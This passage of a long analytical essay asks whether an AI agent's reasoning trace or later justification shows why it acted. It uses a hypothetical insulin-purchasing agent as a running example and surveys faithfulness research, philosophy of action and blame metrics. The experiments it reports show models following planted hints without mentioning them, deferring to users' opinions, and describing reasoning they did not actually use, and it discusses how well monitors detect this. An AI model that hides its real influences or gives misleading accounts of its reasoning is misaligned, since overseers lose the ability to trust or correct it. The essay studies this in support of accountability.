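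Apparent changes of mind in the written reasoning seem to be related to internal changes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote passages of reconsideration, realisation or backtracking about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither the internal change nor the written one consistently came first.

An accurate early prediction of a model's answer does not show why the model favours that answer, or that later text could not have changed it. A friend might correctly predict what you will order before you open the menu, even if a higher price would have changed your mind. The purchasing agent could write a long, even-handed comparison of the saving with the clinic's needs after its order was already predictable. The considerations in it might still be the ones that determined the order earlier, but the comparison would give the false impression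 that the agent was still undecided.

In 2025, a team at Anthropic tried to trace the computation itself, studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. This justification, written after the answer, was a good explanation of how to add the two numbers but did not describe how the model had added them.

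### Predicting behaviour on a changed input

If a trace explains why an agent acted, it should help us predict what the agent would do in a slightly different case. If the only reason in the purchasing agent's trace for switching suppliers is the saving, we should expect the agent to stay with the old supplier if the prices were equal.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a second language model, the simulator, the original question together with the first model's trace and answer, and had it predict the first model's answer to a changed question. They then repeated the exercise without the trace:

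value of the trace = accuracy with question, trace and answer − accuracy with question and answer only

The subtraction matters because a simulator can often guess correctly from the answer alone. When a language model generated the changed questions (by swapping "most" for "least", for example), Hase and Potts kept only those on which the simulator and the first model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by solving the question itself.

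The traces of gpt-oss-120b helped very little on these questions. They raised the simulator's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on two sets of problems, one on logical entailment and one on justice. After Hase and Potts trained the model to write traces that helped the simulator, the gain rose to 2.4 points for entailment and 3 for justice.

Training helped far more with planted hints, where the simulator had to predict what the model would have answered without the hint. On the entailment problems, the simulator could identify 12% of hint-driven answers from the trace before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Much of the training material consisted of traces that the model itself had rewritten to mention that the hint had influenced it.

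In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and the model must say whether this was morally unacceptable. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and wrote that the act was rude but minor. After training it still answered no, but wrote that it would normally say yes and that "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." (Hase and Potts say that the earlier trace did not mention the user's opinion. The trace they print does mention it, but gives no sign that it affected the answer.)

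The training improved the account but did not remove the deference, and the improvement was uneven. In a test on another model, a score that rewards correct detection and penalises false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Training on planted hints also did not help with the more general questions. A trace can support good predictions without having caused anything. For example, the sentence about adjusting the response could be accurate even if it played no part in the adjustment.

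### The dispute over omissions

Researchers disagree about what these omissions show. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, object to treating a trace as an interpretation of the model, because the model may have relied on shortcuts that the trace omits. They found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treated traces as interpretations.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint test confuses an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A model carries out a vast number of calculations in parallel, and any readable text must omit most of them. They also show that tests of faithfulness disagree. In one alternative test, researchers adjust the model's weights until it "unlearns" a single step of the trace, then check whether its answer changes when it responds without a trace. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that they could examine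 passed this test, though all had failed the hint test. But this standard is generous, because a whole trace passes if just one of its steps matters.

They also argue from repeated sampling. They had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with gemma-3-4b. The chance rose with group size, which they took as a sign of incompleteness. I think this is weak evidence about any particular trace.

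If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time. But an investigator usually has only the trace that came before the act. Larger groups made little difference for the hints that used black squares or a data field, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that these omissions look like genuine unfaithfulness.

Some omissions matter much more to blame than others. When the woman told her neighbour that she was selling her car because she hardly drove any more, she left out what he had asked about.

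To learn which faithfulness metrics to trust, researchers need cases where they already know what produced the answer. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) test metrics on such cases. These cases are hard to find in ordinary use, and METR points out that where researchers can easily discover what a model computed, they need its reasoning trace less.

### Reasoning that a task requires

Most of these experiments use very simple hints. A model can take in "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it is unsurprising when its trace omits the hint. METR wanted to know what happens when the hint takes work to understand.

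METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, and others had to be worked out. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR had the models respond to the clues immediately, without writing any reasoning first, to see whether they needed a reasoning trace to understand them.

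METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model had used a clue that it could not understand without writing out its reasoning. The written reasoning plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs, and METR was not certain about those three.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it either shows every major step or acknowledges the clue. When METR required an acknowledgment, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. In an example METR invented for the clue "7 + 8 * 2", the trace attributes the numbers to a dream but does the arithmetic correctly, so it passes the relaxed test. An investigator reading it would learn how the model reached 23 but would be misled about where the numbers came from.

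METR also had another model, o3, judge whether a trace came from a run that used a clue. METR gave it the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, which the traces often didn't mention. But METR had forcefully instructed the models to use the clues, and the runs without clues involved easier problems and different instructions. Those differences may have made the judge's task easier than it would be in practice.

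Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without disclosing it, but chose the answer suggested by a complex hint about as often as they would have with no hint. For simple hints, the excess of undisclosed hint-following ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. The contrast between recall questions and science questions in *Reasoning Theater* is consistent with this pattern.

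Some of the purchasing agent's motives should therefore be easier to find than others. To close the clinic by causing a shortage, it would have to work out which supplier is likely to fail, when the clinic's stock will run out and what the hospital group will do next. That much planning would probably show in the trace. A bias towards whichever supplier is listed first requires no planning and might not show there. METR gives a similar example, in which a model takes a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV.

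Even when an agent must write out its reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning may not include its motive. An agent might need to write out delivery dates to compare them, but not need to write why it prefers the later one. These findings may also not apply to newer models, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### What an assessor of blame may infer

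A trace is most useful as evidence of what an agent had worked out. Suppose the purchasing agent calculates that the clinic's insulin will run out on the 12th, then sets the new supplier's first delivery for the 15th because that date is cheaper. If the agent had to write out the calculation to find the date of the shortage, and the order uses the result, an assessor has good reason to treat the shortage as foreseen. A passing remark that small clinics sometimes run short would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show that the agent connected this general point with the order.

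A trace's failure to mention the clinic is weaker evidence. The omission carries some weight if the harm required planning and the trace sets out the rest of the plan in detail, but little if the suspected influence was simple, especially if it came through a tool. An assessor who suspects that the manager's email influenced the agent should run the agent repeatedly with and without the email, rather than conclude from the trace alone that it had no effect.

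The same caution applies to credit for careful deliberation. If the agent writes a page weighing the clinic's needs against a small saving, it may already have been certain to choose the saving. Rerunning the agent several times, stopping the trace at different points or changing how badly the clinic needs the insulin, would give a better idea of whether the weighing made any difference. If nobody can rerun the agent, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, the assessor may be able to establish that the agent foresaw the shortage but not why it placed the order.

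## When does a justification count as a reason the system acted on?

The morning after a clinic runs out of insulin, a nurse asks the purchasing agent why it changed suppliers. The agent replies, "I moved the order because the new supplier is 12% cheaper and its delivery record is good enough for a clinic of your size." If both claims are true, they are justifying reasons, meaning that they count in favour of the switch. The nurse wants to know whether the agent acted on either of them.

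The answer depends partly on what it means to act on a reason, which philosophers describe in very different ways. Donald Davidson focuses on whether the reason caused the action. Elizabeth Anscombe considers whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to the action, and Robert Brandom considers the commitments speakers undertake when they give a reason. An agent's justification can fit one of these accounts well and another badly.

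### Did the consideration bring the action about?

Davidson (1963), in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, points out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a woman hardly drives her car, which is a reason to sell it, but she sells it to pay the rent. Davidson argues that the difference is causal. She sells the car for the money only if her desire for money, together with her belief that selling the car would raise it, causes her to sell.

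The agent's reply came too late to cause the switch, but the considerations it mentions were already in the price list and the delivery records, and the causal test applies to those considerations. Suppose the hospital group reruns the agent 100 times on the original data and 100 times on each of two altered versions. The results below are invented.

| What the agent has in front of it | Runs in which it switches supplier |
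| --- | --- |
| New supplier 12% cheaper, good delivery record | 94 |
| Prices equal, good delivery record | 7 |
| New supplier 12% cheaper, poor delivery record | 92 |

On these figures, the price passes the test, but the delivery record fails because the agent would almost always have switched regardless of how bad the deliveries were. In half of its reply, then, the agent cited something that made hardly any difference.

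A consideration can also fail this test and still have been a cause. If the agent had read the manager's email praising the cheaper supplier, and the email alone was enough to make it switch, it would still switch when the prices were equal. The price might still have caused the switch in the original run. To find out, the group would have to remove the email as well as make the prices equal.

The opposite mistake is possible too, because a consideration can cause an action without being the agent's reason for it. Davidson raised this problem in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish and his belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man in order to be rid of him. Davidson despaired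 of spelling out how a wish and a belief must cause an action for the agent to have acted for that reason.

A long price list could cause a similar problem for the purchasing agent. A language model can take in only limited text at once, so the list might push out the clinic's instruction never to change its insulin supplier without calling first. If the group deleted the list, the instruction would fit again and the agent would keep the old supplier, so the prices would look like the reason for the switch. The group could check by substituting a list of the same length with equal prices. If the agent still switched, it had not been responding to the saving.

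Even a careful experiment of this kind shows only that information about price made a difference, and that the difference depended on what the information meant. But Davidson required a belief and a wish, and Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify those inside a language model. Few people would say that a thermostat acts for a reason, although it also responds to the right information when it turns the heating off in a warm room and leaves it on in a cold one.

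### Does the question "why?" apply?

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. If a neighbour asks why you are standing on her hose and you didn't know you were, you can reject the question by saying "I didn't realise I was". The question also fails to apply when the only true answer is a cause, as in Anscombe's example of a man who paces up and down because a military band excites him. But someone who says "no particular reason" accepts the question, just as someone with no money in their pocket can properly answer "none" when asked how much they have there.

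Whether we can sensibly ask for a person's reason depends on how we describe what they did. Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the tank of a house after someone has poisoned the source. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside, all at once. If he doesn't know about the poison, we can sensibly ask his reason for pumping but not his reason for poisoning them.

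With one order, the purchasing agent changed the supplier, lowered the group's costs and left the clinic without insulin. Its reply explains why it changed the supplier, but the nurse may want to know why it left her patients without insulin. If nothing in the agent's processing connected the order with the shortage, the honest reply is that it did not know it was causing one. Its answer about price could make her think it had weighed the shortage against the saving.

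Anscombe also holds that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. She illustrates this with a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both say butter and the man bought margarine, he made a mistake in his shopping, while the detective made one in his notes.

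This comparison counts against the reply to the nurse. The agent wrote that reply from a log of what it had done, so it was in much the same position as the detective. The reasoning trace is more plausibly like the shopping list, because the agent wrote it before the order and could have used it to decide what to order.

An agent's response to a mismatch between its trace and its action could be a sign of whether it treats the trace as a plan. Suppose the agent's order drops a supplier that its trace said to keep, and someone points this out. If the agent cancels the order, it is treating the trace as a plan that the order should have followed. If it writes a new argument for the order it sent, it is treating the trace as something to change to fit what it did.

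Anscombe thought that animals, such as a cat stalking a bird, could have intentions without being able to express them. Language models, by contrast, produce sentences that look like expressions of intention whenever anyone asks, and it is hard to tell whether there is an intention behind them. A model's answer to "why?" therefore doesn't show that it acted intentionally.

Davidson would object that Anscombe's test leaves out causes. The question "why?" applies to the woman's sale of her car, and she can give a sensible answer, but we don't know whether it was her real reason unless we know what moved her. A defender of Anscombe could reply that finding the cause of what a thermostat does doesn't make it the kind of action a person can answer for. Both points seem right. If so, an investigator needs causal evidence to choose between possible reasons, and something more to show that the agent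 had reasons at all.

### Who has to stand by the answer?

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) draws attention to what happens after someone gives a reason. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) uses Brandom's account to assess a chatbot's explanations. On this account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and other people may draw out its consequences and hold the speaker to them. Entitlement to the claim is a separate matter, and a speaker can lose it when the claim conflicts with something else they have accepted. They then have to defend, repair or withdraw the claim.

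The commitments can go well beyond what the speaker had in mind, because they depend on what else is true or accepted. In an example Muhammad takes from Brandom, "it's red" supports "it's ripe" if the berry is a raspberry, but supports "it's unripe" if the berry is a blackberry.

When the purchasing agent writes that the delivery record is "good enough for a clinic of your size", it implies that it had grounds for saying so, and that a supplier which often failed small clinics would not have been good enough. If the nurse finds three missed deliveries to small clinics in the past two months of the same record, the agent has to explain why these don't matter or take back "good enough". If it takes this back, it should also reconsider next month's order, because an apology followed by the same order makes no difference to the nurse.

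Giving way too easily would also be a bad sign. If the nurse had misread the record and the three missed deliveries were the old supplier's, an agent that apologised would be deferring to her rather than correcting a mistake. A fair commitment test should therefore include bad objections as well as good ones.

Muhammad tried the commitment test on Claude Sonnet in November 2025, asking it whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give "genuine comfort", and that their risks call for regulation rather than a ban, which would be disproportionate.

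Muhammad then had the model reconsider this in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these were serious problems but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. It did not explain how people's choices could still be free if companies were manipulating them.

Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increased social withdrawal and worsened mental health. The model replied that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and make a ban easier to defend. But it treated the findings mostly as hypothetical and never stated that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own.

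The model's failure to withdraw its claim seems to me weak evidence for this conclusion. Muhammad had made up the findings for the test, and a careful person asked to consider them would also answer with "if". The findings also don't strictly contradict the claim about comfort, since something can comfort people in the evening and harm them over several years, as alcohol does. A more revealing test would give a model real evidence against something it had claimed, then check whether its later answers to related questions took that evidence into account. Muhammad acknowledges that one short exchange is a narrow test.

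Another question is who owes the nurse a defence of the reply. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions create obligations towards particular people. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes it to the friend, not to the public, to be right and to have grounds for the claim. Several philosophers think that when a chatbot makes an assertion, the people or company behind it have these obligations, because they are speaking through the machine.

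Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. But he thinks it fails for a more advanced assistant that keeps learning from its user. Suppose such an assistant wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, or fails to turn the oven on at six. Amazon sold you a product that works as described and still has to learn, and it neither controlled this particular mistake nor can explain it, so resenting Amazon for it seems misplaced. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really make assertions, which would leave us with no words for what they do. He prefers to extend the notion. (Others deny that a language model can undertake a commitment at all.)

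The purchasing agent looks more like the chocolate case, because it buys insulin on the hospital group's behalf. The nurse can reasonably hold the group to what its agent told her, and the group can defend the statement or correct it. She then has someone to complain to, but she still doesn't know why the agent placed the order. The group might decide to keep the new supplier because of the 12% saving. That would make the saving the group's reason for keeping the supplier, but not necessarily the agent's reason for switching. Similarly, a press officer can take full responsibility for a company's explanation without knowing whether it is true.

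### People misreport their reasons too

This may seem to hold machines to an unfair standard, since psychologists have found that people can be badly wrong about why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects much of the evidence. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them when the researchers asked.

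In another study, students memorised pairs of words before they answered apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across all such questions, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the words when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

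Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause. In one experiment they described, participants read a job applicant's file and judged her. Details such as whether she had spilled coffee varied between participants, who then reported how much each detail had influenced them. For most of the judgments, these reports had little relation to the real influences, but they closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the file.

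In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and had them choose the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three occasions, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

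People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% counting everyone who later reported a suspicion. The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had turned down. The researchers found no real difference between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

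Nobody concludes from this that people never act for reasons, or that the shoppers were not responsible for anything they bought. So it seems unfair to conclude that the purchasing agent had no reason just because its reply to the nurse misdescribes what happened.

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had overstated their case, because many of the effects could be seen only by comparing groups of people. Each shopper saw one row of stockings and couldn't know how often other shoppers chose the pair on the right. Position and perceived quality may also both explain the choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing the first items they look at, which may have made the last pair seem better. If so, a shopper who said she liked the knit was reporting an impression that did affect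 her choice, even though the impression was mistaken and she didn't know its cause. Similarly, a planted hint can change a model's answer by changing the argument in its trace.

This objection doesn't explain the photographs, because nobody can have chosen one face for earrings that only the other face had. People can also be careless about moral questions, not just trivial choices. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse some of the moral opinions that participants had just given. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said.

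A better reply is that people, even when they explain their choices wrongly, are using a theory of how people choose. A shopper guessing why she chose a pair of stockings is one of the people her theory describes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves thought that such theories are often right, so that people often give correct reports. A language model learned to give explanations mainly from human writing, so the explanation that comes most easily to it may describe how a person would have reached the result. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it accurately described a method people use, but not the one it had used itself. The agent's reply to the nurse may similarly describe how a sensible human buyer would have chosen a supplier.

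Muhammad instead replies that human failures happen within a practice that can repair them. Someone who contradicts herself today can hear about it next week, admit the conflict and treat the correction as binding. Muhammad thinks nothing similar is true of Claude, and that its readers supply most of the continuity between its answers.

There is some evidence that even a false explanation can shape what people do next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) repeated the photograph experiment and then had participants choose again between the same faces. Participants became more likely to pick the face that the experimenter passed off as their choice. Someone who wrongly explains that she chose a face for the earrings may therefore choose that face the next time.

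Muhammad's reply works well against a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh, but less well against machines in general, because developers can have an agent read a file of its past statements before it acts. If the purchasing agent read its promise about reliable deliveries before every order, and the promise changed what it bought, the nurse could hold it to the promise in at least a practical sense.

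The comparison with people therefore shows only that an agent can have a reason even if its explanation is false or incomplete. We credit the shoppers with reasons because of other things they do, such as comparing prices and returning stockings that tear, not because they explained one choice well. We need similar evidence about the purchasing agent, and the fact that people misexplain their choices doesn't provide it.

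### Moral performance and moral competence

Researchers who test the moral judgment of language models face the nurse's problem on a larger scale, because a model can give an excellent moral answer without having a good reason for it. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces their starting point to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it in particular situations.

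Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, "You can perform well but not understand." The models have been trained on most of the moral test questions that experts have devised, along with the commentary on them, so they may be reproducing familiar answers. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They recommend testing models on new and deliberately awkward cases, and making small changes to the details. For example, deceiving your spouse is more acceptable if you are planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference, so a competent model should change its answer only for the party. It should also give the same answer when only the format changes. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice.

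This is essentially the causal test applied to many cases. It measures a general capacity, so it can't show why a model gave one particular answer. A hospital buyer who understands patients' needs may still switch suppliers out of spite, and an agent with no general grasp of those needs may on one occasion switch for a good reason.

Few evaluations have tested even the general capacity. According to *Position* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed the field in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that only some papers assessed the justifications models gave. Those papers mostly checked surface features, such as consistency, or collected subjective ratings, without testing whether the reasoning supported the decision.

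### Studies of moral justification

Four studies look closely at moral justifications. In all of them, the models consider dilemmas described to them and have no action to carry out. The studies assume that it makes sense to ask a model for its reasons, so they do not address Anscombe's test.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, using three styles of prompt and collecting three responses to each. One was the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man should save his wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. A language model sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying abstract principles.

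The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses and stage 4 for 10%, compared with roughly 20% and 50% among people. The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00, and changing the prompt style made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

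Their most relevant evidence for the causal test is on whether the justifications matched the choices. Overall, the two were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage arguments for choices that the researchers judged more typical of lower stages. A clear mismatch is some reason to doubt that the argument produced the choice, but a match is much weaker evidence that it did, because a model could choose first and then fit the argument to the choice.

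The mismatches are hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, not the choices they make. Someone can defend stealing the drug, or refusing to steal it, at any stage. Kasat and colleagues also take the fact that the models stayed at the same stage across dilemmas as a sign that they were not responding to the details. But a person who appeals to rights when discussing both a theft and a broken promise would be placed at the same stage both times, even if she had thought carefully about each. The researchers grant that their evidence is correlational. They never challenged the models' answers, so the study has no bearing on the commitment test.

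Chiu and colleagues built *MoReBench* (2025) to score the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. One criterion, for example, is whether the reasoning identifies everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A language model checks which criteria a reasoning trace meets, and the trace gains or loses points according to their weights.

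Across 14 models, the traces satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the weighing criteria, and Qwen3-235B satisfied 65%. Larger models did not reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If they are right, a model may score low because its trace omits considerations that still influenced its answer.

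They also compared the traces' scores with those of the final responses. Across models, the correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after a correction for length, but with so few models even the higher figure could be due to chance. Even a strong correlation would show only that models which write good traces also write good responses, not that a particular response rested on the considerations in its trace.

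*MoReBench* is meant to be neutral about conclusions. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55. This neutrality is sensible in a test of reasoning quality, but we can learn little from a good score about why a model reached one conclusion and not the other. The benchmark is therefore relevant to whether models can recognise justifying reasons, but hardly relevant to the causal test or the commitment test.

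Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores underrate the models. They had models write criteria for 100 of the cases, as the philosophers had done, instead of scoring open-ended answers. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of the philosophers', compared with 71% for its open-ended answers. Much smaller models also did well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81%, compared with 54% in its answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

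This is good evidence that a model's answer can leave out considerations that the model is able to identify. That matters for blame, because an agent that lists "patients who depend on this supply" when asked for a checklist can hardly be excused as incapable of recognising the problem. But being able to list a consideration doesn't show that the agent acted on it. The purchasing agent might write a thorough checklist about the clinic and then order on price alone.

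*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) comes closest to the nurse's situation, because it separates the reasoning a model writes before its verdict from the justification it gives afterwards. Nine models responded to 200 dilemmas with no obviously right answer. A language model then classified each piece of reasoning and each justification by its type of argument and asked questions suited to that type. For an argument that relies on consequences, for example, a suitable question is how likely those consequences are. Two language models scored the answers on whether their claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

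The models generally defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was 0.035 for acceptability and 0.027 for sufficiency in the answers to individual questions, with almost no difference in relevance. This may be because the models could see both the reasoning and the justification when they defended the reasoning, but only the justification when they defended that. For most models the reasoning was also longer. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of the extra material. They also had to leave out GPT-5.4's reasoning, which OpenAI encrypts, and use the companies' summaries of the reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

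The reasoning and the justification used the same type of argument in only 58% to 80% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, while arguments that weigh actions against values were less common in the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader. If the purchasing agent changed its argument in this way, its trace might be mostly about a duty to spend public money carefully, while the nurse would read about a 12% saving.

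Some of these changes could be classification errors, since one model did all the classifying and the study doesn't report how often it would label the same argument differently on a second try. But random errors would not easily explain why consequences became twice as common. The result gives some reason not to treat a justification as a summary of the trace. It doesn't show which of the two, if either, describes what produced the verdict, so it bears on the causal test only indirectly.

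The study bears more directly on the commitment test, because the models had to answer objections. They contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences, and hedged more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 55% of its defences, mostly because its answers did not fully address the questions. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models were not merely imitating the surface of moral argument, since an imitation should fail under questioning. This conclusion seems too quick, because the types of argument and their standard questions come from a well-known book, and a model that has learned to imitate arguments may well have learned to imitate the defence of them.

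A model may also defend a position under questioning and not keep to it afterwards. In a companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the same researchers found that these models' moral verdicts failed basic requirements of coherence. The scoring can't distinguish a model that narrows its claim because an objection is good from one that narrows it to avoid committing to a clear position. Henselmans and colleagues think that making this distinction requires a test in which the system has a role and the people its decision affects can accept or reject what it tells them.

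## How does blame depend on what the system could have done instead?

The nurse may accept that the purchasing agent switched suppliers to save money and still blame it, because it could have renewed the old contract. The degree of blame it deserves seems to depend on how much safer renewing would have been and how much more it would have cost. Computer scientists have tried to quantify such comparisons. Some philosophers, however, deny that blame requires an alternative.

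### Working out what would have happened

A causal model consists of variables, such as which supplier the agent chooses, and equations that determine the value of each variable given the others. We can set one variable to a different value, keep the equations for the other variables unchanged, and work out what follows.

Suppose the clinic has so little insulin left that any late delivery causes a shortage. Two equations are then enough:

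delivery is late = the chosen supplier has a problem that week

clinic runs short = delivery is late

The model doesn't determine whether a supplier has a problem, so we have to assign probabilities, say 0.30 for the new supplier and 0.05 for the old one. If we change the supplier to the old one and solve the equations again, the chance of a shortage falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

To judge the agent, we need to know what renewing with the old supplier would have done for this clinic. The rate at which that supplier's customers run short could give a different answer. If most of them are large hospitals with plenty of stock, they will seldom run short even when deliveries are late, so the rate will be too low for a small clinic.

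### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use causal models to define a degree of blameworthiness, which is a number from 0 to 1. They compare what the agent did, a, with each other action it could have taken, a′:

d = chance of the bad outcome if the agent does a − chance of it if the agent does a′ (or 0 if there is no rise)

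blame for a relative to a′ = d × (N − extra cost of a′) ÷ N

The extra cost counts as 0 if a′ would have cost no more than a. The degree of blameworthiness is the largest value for any of the alternatives.

The formula includes cost because we don't usually blame people for refusing to make enormous sacrifices. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. The difference in Tom's chance of dying between the two choices is 1, the largest possible, but few people would blame Bob. Effort, lost time and distress can also count as costs.

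N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost of an alternative reduces the agent's blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

Suppose renewing the old contract would have cost 20 more than switching, on some scale of how much the money matters, and N is 100. Switching raised the chance of a shortage by 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and the cost factor is (100 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.8, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. It would be 0.05 if N were 25 and 0.245 if N were 1,000. A single score therefore means little by itself. Comparing the scores for two orders is more informative, as long as the assessor uses the same N for both.

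Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, wrote software that learns the probabilities and preferences from data and calculates this measure. In an example based on artificial data about lung cancer, relying on a CT scan alone scored 0.013, and relying on a more accurate test alone scored 0.000. Hammond and Belle could check that the scores moved in sensible directions, for example that an action scored zero if it made the bad outcome less likely. But they thought that measuring whether the scores were correct would be very difficult, and perhaps impossible without a large survey of people's opinions.

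Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately for each outcome. They imagine that six people die after someone fails to pull a lever that might have saved one of them. This person bears some blame for that death but none for the other five. Similarly, renewing the old contract might have kept a local warehouse open, but that would not add to the agent's blame for the shortage.

The measure also depends only on what was likely beforehand, so the agent scores 0.20 whether the insulin arrives late or on time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a separate definition of causation for what actually happened.

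### Whose probabilities count

The 0.20 figure depends on the agent having estimated the risk at 30%. The figures would change if the agent had been certain there would be a shortage, or had never considered the clinic.

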